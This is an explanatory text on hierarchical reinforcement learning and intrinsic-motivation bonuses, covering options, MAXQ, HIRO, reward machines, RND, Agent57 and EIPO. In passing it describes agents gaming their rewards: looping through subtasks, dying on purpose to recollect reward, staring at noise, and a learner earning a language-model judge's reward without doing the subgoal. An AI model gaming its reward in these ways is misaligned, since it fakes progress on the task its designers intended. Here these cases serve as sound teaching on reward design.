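In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) call a skill of this kind an *option*. An option has a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow, and a stopping condition. In their example, a door-opening option can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops when the door is open. The robot's key-fetching option could start anywhere in the depot and stop when the robot has the key.

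The upper learner treats each option as one long action. If option $o$ runs for $k$ steps and ends in state $s'$, the Q-learning update becomes

$$Q(s, o) \leftarrow Q(s, o) + \alpha \left( R + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s', o') - Q(s, o) \right)$$

where $R$ is the discounted task reward collected during those $k$ steps. On the finer map of the town, fetching the key takes six steps and delivering the parcel takes six more. With a discount factor of 0.9, delivering is worth $0.9^5 \times 10 \approx 5.90$ to a robot that has the key, and fetching the key is worth $0.9^6 \times 5.90 \approx 3.14$. The upper learner makes two decisions instead of twelve. If it picks at random from four options each time, it gets both right once in 16 attempts, compared with once in about 17 million for random steps.

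These odds are for a robot that already has the skills. To train a skill, or option, Sutton and colleagues give each state where the option can end a *subgoal value* $g(s)$, and run Q-learning on the task's rewards plus that final value. They tested this on a grid of rooms joined by hallways. Each option had a subgoal value of 1 for its target hallway and 0 for anywhere else outside its room. The agent moved at random and the task gave no reward, but the estimates for all eight options approached their correct values. An agent can therefore practise skills before it has earned any task reward.

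Sutton and colleagues assumed that somebody had already chosen the hallways as subgoals. Other researchers have proposed rules for finding subgoals automatically, such as looking for states that are common on successful trips but rare on failed ones, or looking for doorways between densely connected areas. The first rule requires some successful trips, which a robot with a sparse reward lacks.

### Keeping pseudo-rewards out of the task's value

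*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) presents MAXQ, a method in which a programmer divides the task into subtasks that can call one another like subroutines. Each subtask has a rule for when it ends, a list of the actions and subtasks it may use, and a pseudo-reward for each way it can end. Dietterich usually sets the pseudo-reward to 0 for a desired ending and to a large penalty, such as −100, for any other.

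MAXQ splits the value of calling subtask $a$ from within task $i$ into two parts:

$$Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)$$

$V(a, s)$ is the expected task reward while $a$ runs, and the *completion function* $C(i, s, a)$ is the expected reward from then until task $i$ is finished. Suppose the robot gets a reward of −1 for each step, there is no discounting, fetching the key takes three steps, and delivering takes four more steps and earns 10. Then $V$ is −3, $C$ is $10 - 4 = 6$, and the value of fetching the key is their sum, 3.

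Now suppose the designer gives the key-fetching subtask a pseudo-reward of 5. If the program included it in $V$, the value of fetching the key would be 2 instead of $-3$, and the robot would again have a reason to hang the key up and refetch it. MAXQ prevents this by learning two completion functions for each subtask. One includes the pseudo-reward, and the program uses it to choose actions within the subtask. The other counts only task rewards under those same actions, and the program uses it to choose what the parent task calls.

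Dividing a task into subtasks does not by itself speed up learning. In Dietterich's main example, a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid picks up a passenger at one of four places and takes them to another. Ordinary Q-learning stores 3,000 values for this task, while MAXQ stores 14,000 if every subtask uses the full state. In a harder version, with unreliable steering and passengers who sometimes changed their destination, this form of MAXQ took longer to converge than Q-learning.

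MAXQ did better when each subtask ignored facts it didn't need, such as the passenger's destination while the taxi was on its way to the pickup. It then reached the best policy its hierarchy allowed in about 40,000 steps, half as many as Q-learning needed to reach the same level. But Q-learning went on to reach the best policy overall, which MAXQ couldn't do because its hierarchy responded slowly when a passenger changed destination. Dietterich removed this disadvantage by letting the program reconsider its choice of subtask more and more often, until it did so after every step.

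### The nearer exit and the longer route

A robot can do every subtask well and still do the whole task badly. Suppose the robot has just picked up a key in a room with two exits and now has to drive to a locker.

| Exit | Steps from the hook | Steps from the exit to the locker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back door | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Front door | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The subtask "leave the room" ends at either door, and the designer gave both doors the same pseudo-reward. Since every step has a reward of -1, the learner for this subtask takes the back door, which is closer. The learner for the next subtask then takes the shortest route from there. The result is *recursively optimal*, meaning each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks it calls. A *hierarchically optimal* policy has the highest total reward of all the policies that fit the hierarchy. In this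 example, it uses the front door and takes four fewer steps overall.

Dietterich uses a similar maze and shows how to correct the learner's choice of exit. The designer can set each exit's pseudo-reward to the value of the rest of the route, which is −9 for the back door and −3 for the front door (leaving out the parcel's reward, which is the same either way). The totals are then −11 for the back door and −7 for the front door, so the learner chooses the front door. But a designer who knows these values has already solved much of the problem. An earlier method starts with guesses for the pseudo-rewards and revises them until the policy is hierarchically optimal. But it has to solve the hierarchy again after each revision, and Dietterich notes that this isn't always faster than learning without a hierarchy.

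The designer can also define one subtask for each door and let the upper learner choose between them. This works if there are few doors and the designer realises that the choice matters.

Dietterich accepts recursive optimality because it lets the program learn a subtask independently of what the subtask is for. The correct pseudo-rewards for the two doors depend on which locker comes next, so learning with them would require the destination as an input. With equal pseudo-rewards, the robot can learn just once how to leave the room and use the same skill for every delivery.

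Hierarchically optimal policies can also be worse than the best policy overall. If the hierarchy always requires the robot to fetch the key before delivering, the robot will fetch it even when the lockers are already open. Dietterich reports that in the options framework, an upper learner that can also choose single actions will eventually find the best policy overall. But he adds that it is hard to prove anything about how much the options then help, and that they may even slow learning down.

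A badly chosen ending for a subtask can also cause the endless loops that separate rewards were meant to prevent. Suppose the delivery subtask ends when the robot reaches the locker or goes back into the key room, and the designer counts either as success. When the robot is just outside the room, going back in is the quickest way to finish, so the delivery subtask sends it back in. The upper learner then calls "leave the room" again, and the cycle repeats. Dietterich describes this mistake in his own maze and says such errors are easy to make.

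### Subgoals from objects on a screen

*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) combined subgoals with deep Q-networks in a program called h-DQN. One network, the *meta-controller*, receives the state and picks a subgoal. Another, the *controller*, receives the state and the subgoal and chooses actions until it reaches the subgoal or the episode ends. A separate *internal critic* checks whether the controller has reached the subgoal and rewards it if so. The meta-controller receives the total extrinsic reward collected while the controller pursued that subgoal.

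They first tested the idea on a row of six states, using tables instead of neural networks. The agent starts in the second state, and the episode ends when it reaches the first. It earns 1 if it has visited the sixth state by then and 0.01 if it hasn't. When the agent tries to move right, it succeeds half the time and otherwise moves left. Ordinary Q-learning learned to go straight to the first state and collect 0.01. The hierarchical agent, which could choose any state as a subgoal, averaged about 0.13. An agent that always tried to move right until it reached the sixth state would get there one time in five and average about 0.21, so the hierarchical agent earned more than half of what was possible.

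The main test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with a problem much like the robot's. In the first room, the player has to climb down ladders and cross the floor to get a key for 100 points, then take it to a door for another 300. An ordinary deep Q-network scored 0, and the best earlier system that Kulkarni and colleagues cite averaged 4.16. They first trained the controller on randomly chosen subgoals for about 2.3 million steps. After about 2 million more steps with both networks learning, h-DQN was earning around 400 points per episode, the total for the key and the door.

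The subgoals came from an object detector that Kulkarni and colleagues built for the game. It located objects such as the ladders, the doors and the key, and the controller earned its reward for moving the player to the chosen one. The ordinary deep Q-network wasn't given these objects, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having two levels from the benefit of being told which objects might matter. The two-level program still had to learn which objects to visit and in what order. Kulkarni and colleagues list automatic object discovery among the things still needed to solve the whole game.

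### Subgoals that the program learns

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) explains that options tend to collapse when a designer trains both levels together on the task's reward to avoid choosing subgoals. Either one option takes over the whole task, or the upper level switches options at every step and controls everything itself.

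Their own design has an upper network called the Manager and a lower one called the Worker. The Manager learns to represent states as lists of numbers, and each goal it gives the Worker is a direction in that space. The Worker's intrinsic reward measures how closely the agent's recent movement in the space matches those goals, using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the movement is in the goal's direction and −1 when it is in the opposite direction. If the goal is (1, 0) and the state changes by (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6.

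The Manager learns only from the task's reward. If the next ten steps go better than expected, the program turns the Manager's goal towards the direction in which the state actually changed. Vezhnevets and colleagues keep the Manager's training separate from the Worker's because otherwise the goals would become internal signals with no particular meaning. The Worker receives the task's reward plus a weighted intrinsic reward, so the two rewards are less separate than in MAXQ.

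Vezhnevets and colleagues report that the system did much better than a strong baseline on tasks that required memory or had long delays before a reward. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, many of its goals matched recognisable points along the route, although nobody had given it a list of objects.

HIRO, a method from Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, uses the agent's observations directly instead of learning a new representation. Every few steps, the upper policy asks for a change in the agent's position, and the lower policy loses reward in proportion to its distance from the target:

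$$r = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

Suppose the delivery robot is at (2, 3) on the street grid and receives the goal (4, 0), so its target is (6, 3). If it moves to (3, 3), its reward is −3 and the remaining goal becomes (3, 0). The lower policy gets useful feedback from its first step, even if the upper policy is still choosing goals at random.

Training both levels at once makes the upper policy's stored data outdated. Early in training, the upper policy might set a subgoal of six blocks east, but the lower policy steers badly and the robot ends up two blocks north, where it happens to deliver a parcel. The program records that the subgoal of six blocks east earned 10. Once the lower policy has learned to steer, the same subgoal takes the robot six blocks east, where there is no locker, so the record is misleading even though the streets and rewards have not changed.

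HIRO corrects old records by replacing the goal. It compares ten candidates: the original goal, the change in position that occurred, and eight random goals close to that change. It keeps the one under which the current lower policy would be most likely to take the recorded actions. In the example, this would probably change the goal to about two blocks north, which makes the record useful again.

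Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot that had to gather apples while avoiding bombs, walk through a maze, push a block out of its way, or push a block into a gap and cross it. The table shows the score for gathering and the success rate for the other tasks, averaged over ten runs of 10 million steps.

| Method | Gather | Maze | Push | Cross a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
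| HIRO | 3.02 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Version of FeUdal Networks | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Varied skills trained first, then frozen | 1.92 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The zeros make the comparison with FeUdal Networks look more decisive than it is. The original code wasn't available, so Nachum and colleagues added the method's main features to their own program but left out the Manager's special memory. They also tested the method on walking robots, although it was designed for video games.

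HIRO did quite well on the easier tasks without the correction, but the correction helped considerably with pushing and crossing. On the gathering task, a version that trained the lower policy first and then froze it beat full HIRO. Freezing keeps the old data valid, so Nachum and colleagues concluded that their correction was still imperfect. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) later found that replacing goals sped up learning on a U-shaped maze, and that HIRO's method of replacing them worked better than hindsight relabelling, which treats the place the agent reached as its goal.

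HIRO chooses its own targets, but Nachum and colleagues limited them to positions of the robot's body and joints. With the same limit, the delivery robot's upper policy could send it to the hook but couldn't set "have the key" as a target.

### Reward machines

A designer who knows the steps of a task can write them into the reward function. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, point out that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. A *reward machine* has a finite set of states, including a starting state, and moves between them when certain events happen. In the simple version, each transition gives a fixed reward.

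Suppose the robot takes the key whenever it reaches the hook, opens the locker door if it reaches the lock with the key, and delivers its parcel if it reaches the locker with the door open. The machine for "fetch key, open door, deliver" is

$$u_0 \xrightarrow{\text{key},\; 0} u_1 \xrightarrow{\text{door},\; 0} u_2 \xrightarrow{\text{parcel},\; 10} \text{end}$$

Otherwise, the machine stays in its current state and outputs a reward of 0. For example, if the robot reaches the locker before fetching the key, the machine stays in $u_0$.

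If the agent's state includes only the robot's location, this reward isn't Markov, because arriving at the locker sometimes earns 10 and sometimes nothing. Adding the machine's state fixes this, because arriving at the locker always earns 10 in $u_2$ and 0 in $u_0$ or $u_1$. The agent only has to remember which of three stages it has reached, not its whole route.

Toro Icarte and colleagues note, though, that a finite machine can't base rewards on an unlimited count, such as the number of times the robot has visited a street. The machine also needs a program that detects the events. If that program wrongly detects another key as the right one, the machine moves to $u_1$ too early.

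The agent can use the machine to learn about several stages from one step, a method Toro Icarte and colleagues call *counterfactual experiences for reward machines*. After each step, the program works out what the machine would have done from each of its states and updates the action values for all of them. If the robot drives into the locker without having fetched the key, for example, the program also updates the values for the stage in which the robot already has the key.

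| Machine state before the step | Reward | Machine state after the step |
|---|---|---|
| $u_0$: no key (the real case) | 0 | $u_0$ |
| $u_1$: has the key | 0 | $u_1$ |
| $u_2$: door open | 10 | End |

The robot received no reward, but the program has learned that the same move would earn 10 if the door were open. By the time the robot first opens the door, the program may already have learned the way to the locker. This works because the robot's moves through the streets have the same effects at every stage. If a closed door blocked its path, the environment's state would also have to record whether the door was open.

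Toro Icarte and colleagues report that using the machine's structure helped agents learn from less experience and find better policies, both in small grids and in tasks with continuous movement. Counterfactual updates also avoid the problem of the two exits, because each is an ordinary Q-learning update for the whole task, with no pseudo-reward for reaching the next stage. The robot can therefore still learn to use the front door. If the program instead trained a separate option for each transition, the robot could again learn to take the nearer exit by mistake.

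The designer usually supplies the stages, but Toro Icarte and colleagues say a program can also translate them from other languages for describing tasks, or learn them from data or demonstrations.

### Subgoals proposed by language models

A language model could also write the list of subgoals. Given a description of the depot and the task, it might include fetching the key even if the robot has not yet delivered anything, because its training text contains many examples of keys opening locks. This would help most when rewards are too rare for the robot to discover the subgoal by itself.

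The rest of the system would still have to turn "fetch the key" into a reward. Some program must check whether the robot has the key, as the internal critic does in h-DQN. If the language model judges success, the lower learner may learn to earn the reward without getting the key. The model may also suggest a subgoal the robot can't achieve, such as asking a locksmith for a copy, and the lower learner would then practise without ever earning its pseudo-reward.

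The harm a bad suggestion does depends on how the program uses it. Bad shaping potentials, such as those a vision-language model might supply, leave the best policy unchanged, but a fixed hierarchy built on bad subgoals can rule that policy out. If the language model makes the key a compulsory first step, the robot will fetch it even when the lockers are open. Letting the upper learner skip suggested subgoals and choose single actions removes this limit, but brings back many of the choices the subgoals were meant to eliminate.

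## Intrinsic rewards alongside extrinsic ones

To reward a subgoal, a person or program has to know which intermediate states matter. A designer who doesn't realise that the lockers need a key won't reward the robot for fetching it. The designer can instead reward the robot for doing unfamiliar things, in the hope that it comes across the key along the way.

### Where the boundary lies

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004) explains that psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated when people or animals do it for its own sake rather than to solve a practical problem. Extrinsic motivation comes from the consequences of the behaviour, such as food or money. A later article with the same main title, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, traces the term to a 1950 study of monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any other reward.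 It also describes rats that crossed electrified grids to explore new spaces.

Singh and colleagues reject the idea that animals like exploring only because it has led them to food before. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such a link. A learned reward also loses its effect unless the original reward keeps following it, but exploring stays rewarding even when it doesn't lead to food.

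In machine learning, extrinsic rewards are for the task itself, and the agent computes intrinsic rewards from its own experience. Where a signal arises doesn't determine which kind it is, because all of an animal's reward signals arise inside its body.

Hunger is an internal state, but psychologists usually treat food as an extrinsic reward. Similarly, the robot's low-battery penalty depends on an internal sensor, but it is extrinsic if the company wants to limit battery wear, because it then measures part of the task. A person who works for other people's praise is also extrinsically motivated, even though the pleasure arises in that person's brain.

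A novelty bonus is harder to classify because the designer wrote its rule. It is intrinsic here because the robot's program applies that rule to its own record of visits, and the company doesn't count visits to new streets as success. If the company had sent the robot out to map the town, the same bonus could be the task's own reward.

Singh and colleagues, and Barto, Singh and Lewis in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ in degree. In animals, extrinsic rewards are for behaviour that contributes fairly directly to reproductive success, and intrinsic rewards are for behaviour that contributes more remotely. Even eating, which is extrinsically rewarded, only makes reproduction more likely.

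### The optimal reward problem

Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals get pleasure from food and play. Singh and colleagues turned this difference into a problem for designers. Let $F(h)$ be the designer's measure of success for a whole lifetime $h$, such as the number of parcels delivered. For an agent $A$, the best reward function is the one that leads to the most success after the agent has learned from it:

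$$r^{\star} = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{E}\, \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, E \rangle}\left[F(h)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions the designer considers, and $E$ is an environment drawn from those the agent may face. The set includes the function that rewards success directly, so the best function in the set can't do worse than that one. It may do better if the agent has too little time or memory to find the best policy.

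In one experiment, an agent looked for worms on a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the agent could detect it only when standing on it. After the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent planned its moves with a model it had learned from experience, but it didn't remember which corridors it had just checked.

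Singh and colleagues searched for the best mix of a reward for eating and a bonus of $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The best mix weighted eating at 0.147 and the bonus at 0.989. The table shows the number of worms eaten in a lifetime of 10,000 steps, averaged over 200 sampled environments.

| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
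| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moves at random | 60.5 |
| Best mix of eating and the bonus | 408.7 |

When the agent was rewarded only for eating, its model wrongly predicted food where it had found food before, and the agent got stuck. The bonus kept it moving from corridor to corridor.

The eating-only agent is a weak comparison because it always followed its plan, when even some random moves would have helped it. The bonus also made up for only part of the missing memory. If the corridors join at their open ends, an agent that remembered where it had looked could eat a worm about every 9 steps, or more than 1,100 in a lifetime. A designer who can add that memory should probably do so before searching for a better reward.

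Potential-based shaping wouldn't have the same effect, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. Singh and colleagues point out that this agent needed a lasting change in behaviour, since it got stuck even when following the best policy it could plan for the eating reward.

### Computing a bonus

The simplest bonuses use visit counts, such as $r_{\text{int}} = 1/\sqrt{n}$ for the robot's $n$th visit to a street. Some researchers use $1/n$, which falls faster. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out that counts are of little use when the agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice, as with camera images. *Pseudo-counts* address this by estimating how often the agent has seen similar states.

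*Curiosity* bonuses often use prediction error. The program predicts the next state $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ from the present state and action, then compares it with what happens:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

The robot earns a large bonus on a street where its predictions are poor, and less as they improve.

*Random network distillation*, or RND, uses a different prediction problem. The program creates a neural network $f$ with random parameters and never changes it. It then trains a second network $\hat{f}$ to produce the same output for every observation the robot makes:

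$$r_{\text{int}} = \lVert \hat{f}(s) - f(s) \rVert^2$$

The output of $f$ has no useful meaning, but the second network learns to match it only for the kinds of observation it was trained on. A large error therefore suggests that the observation is new. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits and found that the error on a digit fell as they included more examples of it in training.

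*Learning progress* rewards improvement in prediction. One simple version measures the error $e$ on the same experience before and after an update:

$$r_{\text{int}} = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}$$

If practice on a street reduces the error from 0.6 to 0.4, the robot earns a reward of 0.2. Burda and colleagues say that such measures tend to require a lot of computation, which makes them hard to use on a large scale.

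*Empowerment* measures how much the agent can influence what happens next:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

$I(A; S')$ is the mutual information between the action and the next state, meaning how much knowing the next state reduces uncertainty about the agent's action. The maximum is over all probability distributions over actions. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. A robot at a crossroads with four open roads has 2 bits of empowerment, and it has 0 if it is shut in and can't change its state. The measure can also cover sequences of actions. Empowerment favours places with many options, even after they become familiar.

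### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for prediction error can earn reward by watching something unpredictable. Researchers call this the *noisy-television problem*, after an imagined agent that stays in front of a screen showing random static. A traffic light that turns red (0) or green (1) at random with equal probability can have the same effect on the robot. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 every time, and the robot can earn a bonus at the light forever.

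With RND, the robot's program only has to learn the random network's output for a red light and for a green one, not predict which colour comes next. After enough visits, both errors are close to 0. Learning progress is also 0, because the error in predicting the next colour is 0.25 before and after each update.

| Bonus | Light that changes at random | Screen that always shows new patterns |
|---|---|---|
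| Visit count | Fades | Lasts, unless the program groups similar patterns |
| Prediction error | Lasts | Lasts |
| RND | Fades | Can last |
| Learning progress | Fades | Fades once there is nothing left to learn |
| Empowerment | None | None, if the robot can't control the screen |

Rewarding empowerment can also draw a robot to a television. A remote control with 16 buttons, each for a different channel, would give the robot 4 bits of empowerment, twice as many as the crossroads.

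Burda and colleagues observed the problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Atari game with the key and the door, when they replaced RND's prediction problem with predicting the next observation. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near the edge of a room, the agent couldn't predict which room it would be in next. It learned to go back and forth between two rooms. It scored 400 on average, compared with 8,152 for RND.

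But RND doesn't solve every version of the problem. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann et al., 2020) tested it in mazes whose walls changed colour at random at every step. The RND agent avoided the walls, since hitting one ended the episode, but it didn't explore, because going back and forth between two squares produced enough new patterns to earn intrinsic reward.

Their own method first trains a network to infer which action the agent took between two consecutive observations. Wall colours don't help with this, so the network learns to ignore them. The method then measures novelty using the network's learned representation. The agent explored each maze systematically, one branch at a time. The method might fail if an action takes more than one step to have a visible effect.

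### When the bonus displaces the task

The simplest way to use a bonus is to add it to the task's reward:

$$r = r_{\text{ext}} + \beta\, r_{\text{int}}$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much the bonus counts. Suppose the robot has enough charge for ten steps per shift. It can take a familiar route and deliver a parcel worth 10, or visit ten unfamiliar streets, each with an intrinsic reward of 1. Ignoring discounting and the small bonuses on the familiar route, if $\beta$ is 1.5, exploring is worth 15 and delivering 10, so the robot explores.

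If the bonus falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, exploring the same streets is worth about 10.6 on the second shift and 8.7 on the third, when the robot goes back to delivering. A bonus that reset every shift would keep the robot exploring forever.

In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) give an example in which the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards favour opposite behaviour. A coin lies in an empty room, and touching it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The extrinsic reward favours the shortest path to the coin, but with a large enough novelty bonus, the best policy is to avoid the coin and visit the rest of the room.

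A smaller $\beta$ would prevent this, but it may encourage too little exploration in tasks where rewards are hard to find. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compared an agent trained on the sum of the task reward and an RND bonus with one trained on the task reward alone. Across 61 Atari games, the probability that the agent with the bonus did better was 0.49. The bonus greatly improved performance in *Montezuma's Revenge* but worsened it in *James Bond*.

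### Separate values for the task and the bonus

Burda and colleagues kept the two rewards apart when estimating values. Since returns are additive, their program can estimate the values separately and add them:

$$V = V_{\text{ext}} + V_{\text{int}}$$

Each value can then have its own discount factor. They used 0.999 for the game's rewards and 0.99 for the bonus. A reward of 10 that is 500 steps away is worth about 6.1 with a discount factor of 0.999, but only about 0.07 with 0.99. In their tests, raising the discount factor for the game's rewards from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance, but also raising the bonus's discount factor to 0.999 made it worse.

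The two values can also differ in whether they count rewards after a game ends. If the intrinsic return stopped when the agent died, the possible loss of future bonuses would discourage it from trying a dangerous jump that might lead to a secret room. But the agent can start again and still discover new rooms, so Burda and colleagues let the intrinsic return continue into the next game. They ended the extrinsic return with each game, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

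Letting the intrinsic return continue past the end of a game helped the agent find more rooms, but its average score was about the same. When both returns ended with the game, a single estimate did slightly better than separate ones. The advantage of separate estimates was therefore that the two rewards could be treated differently.

The table compares RND with the same learning algorithm without a bonus, called PPO, on the six hard games in the study.

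| Game | PPO | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

RND made a large difference in three games and little or none in the others. Agents trained on the RND bonus alone found more than half the rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. They picked up keys and opened doors because this led to new rooms.

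The bonus was less useful for long plans. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To get through the last two doors, the agent must leave two easier doors closed, even though opening them would earn points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for those lost points, so the agent rarely finished the level.

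### Learning to explore and to stop exploring

A fading bonus has a drawback, because the agent may lose interest in a place before it has learned what it can do there. Never Give Up, the agent from the colour-changing mazes, uses a bonus that doesn't fade completely:

$$r_{\text{int}} = r_{\text{episode}} \times \min(\max(\alpha, 1),\, 5)$$

The first factor is high for states unlike those the agent has already visited in the current episode, and it resets at the start of each episode. The second uses RND to measure novelty over all of training. It can multiply the bonus by up to 5 in an unfamiliar state and falls to 1 as the state becomes familiar.

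Since this bonus never disappears, the agent needs a way to stop exploring. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained one network to represent 32 policies, each with its own weight $\beta_i$ on the bonus, from 0 to 0.3. They evaluated the agent with the policy whose weight was 0, which was trained only on the game's rewards but shared what the network had learned from exploring.

In *Pong*, a version with a single exploring policy averaged −9.4 points, while the version with 32 policies averaged 19.6, close to the maximum of 21. The full agent averaged about 8,400 in *Pitfall!*, where earlier methods without demonstrations or hand-made features had never scored above zero. But the policies interfered with one another. In *Breakout*, the full agent averaged 533, compared with 838 for R2D2, the agent it was based on. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggested that sharing less of the network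 might help.

They did this in Agent57, which has separate networks for extrinsic and intrinsic action values:

$$Q_j(s, a) = Q_j^{\text{ext}}(s, a) + \beta_j\, Q_j^{\text{int}}(s, a)$$

Both networks learn the values of the same joint policy, which avoids the fault that left the robot waiting between two parcels. At the start of each episode, Agent57 also uses a *bandit* algorithm to choose one of 32 pairs of bonus weight and discount factor. The algorithm favours pairs that have done well recently but keeps trying the others. It compares them by game score alone, so finding new places doesn't make a policy more likely to be chosen unless it also raises the score.

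Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report that Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in the usual test set. Never Give Up had beaten the benchmark on 51. They scored each agent by its best average during training, which is somewhat generous.

Most of this success didn't depend on the intrinsic reward. R2D2 with no intrinsic reward, but with a bandit to choose its discount factor, beat the human benchmark on 54 games and had a higher median score than Agent57. The intrinsic reward mattered most in a few games where points are very hard to find.

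Agent57 also needed a lot of experience, taking 78 billion frames to beat the benchmark in *Skiing*. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that MEME, a later agent, averaged about 41,000 points in *Alien* after 200 million frames, while Agent57 averaged about 3,100 after a billion. Agent57 reached about 253,000 after 90 billion frames.

### Keeping the task's reward first

Chen and colleagues state directly that the bonus should not reduce performance on the task. Let $J_{\text{ext}}$ be the expected task return and $J_{\text{mix}}$ the expected return with the bonus included. Their method, *extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization* (EIPO), aims to solve

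$$\max_{\pi} J_{\text{mix}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{ext}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{ext}}(\pi')$$

Nobody knows the highest possible task return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task's reward alone and compares the two. The mixed policy trains on $(1 + \alpha)\, r_{\text{ext}} + r_{\text{int}}$, with the bonus already scaled. After each round, the program adjusts the multiplier $\alpha$ by an estimate of

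$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \eta \left( J_{\text{ext}}(\pi_{\text{mix}}) - J_{\text{ext}}(\pi_{\text{task}}) \right)$$

$\alpha$ works like the multiplier for a safety limit. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, the step size $\eta$ is 0.1, the mixed policy earns 6 per shift from parcels, and the task-only policy earns 10. Then $\alpha$ rises to 0.9, and the weight on parcels rises from 1.5 to 1.9. If exploring helps the mixed policy earn more than the task-only policy, $\alpha$ falls and the bonus counts for relatively more. The policies take turns collecting experience and both learn from it, so the task-only policy can also benefit from what the mixed one finds.

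In the same 61 Atari games, EIPO had a 0.65 probability of outperforming training on the task reward alone, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary RND bonus. A method that kept the two policies similar but didn't impose the constraint did no better than a version of RND with rescaled game rewards, which suggests that the constraint was important.

On games where the RND bonus already helped, EIPO's average was slightly higher than RND's, but the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. So there is stronger evidence that EIPO prevents the bonus from doing harm than that it improves exploration. EIPO's gains were also less consistent when it used a different bonus, based on prediction error. Chen and colleagues think the starting value of $\alpha$ and its step size may need tuning for each kind of bonus.

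Another approach cancels the bonus before the episode ends. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, extended the theory of potential-based shaping to intrinsic bonuses, which usually depend on more than the current state. As *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains, their conversion pays the bonuses $F_t$ as usual and takes them all back at the last step, $T$:

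$$F'_T = -\sum_{t < T} \gamma^{\,t - T} F_t$$

Suppose the robot earns a bonus of 1 on each of its first two steps and the shift ends on the third. With a discount factor of 0.9, it receives a penalty of $1/0.81 + 1/0.9 \approx 2.35$ on the last step. Discounted to the start of the shift, the penalty and the two bonuses both come to 1.9, so they cancel and the bonuses can't change which policy is best.

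The final deduction can become very large. With a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires a deduction of about 23,000. A second version subtracts an estimate of the average bonus at every step, which should leave less to cancel at the end.

Forbes and colleagues tested the method in two small environments, including one where the agent has to get a key and open a door. The method prevented the agent from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and Wang later developed a more general method that covers every potential-based shaping function.

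Cancelling the bonus is safest when the agent can eventually find the best policy for the task. The agent looking for worms couldn't find that policy, so it needed a reward that permanently changed its behaviour.

### Confidence as a reward for language models

Language models can also train on rewards computed from their own outputs, which is appealing when nobody has the correct answers or a program to check them. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, a method that trains a model using only its own confidence as the reward. The paper's premise is that language models are less confident on difficult problems, so training for confidence should improve their reasoning. It reports improvements in structured reasoning and in following instructions.

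One measure of a language model's confidence is *self-certainty*. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely (*Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling*, 2026). It is 0 if the two match, and rises as the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens.

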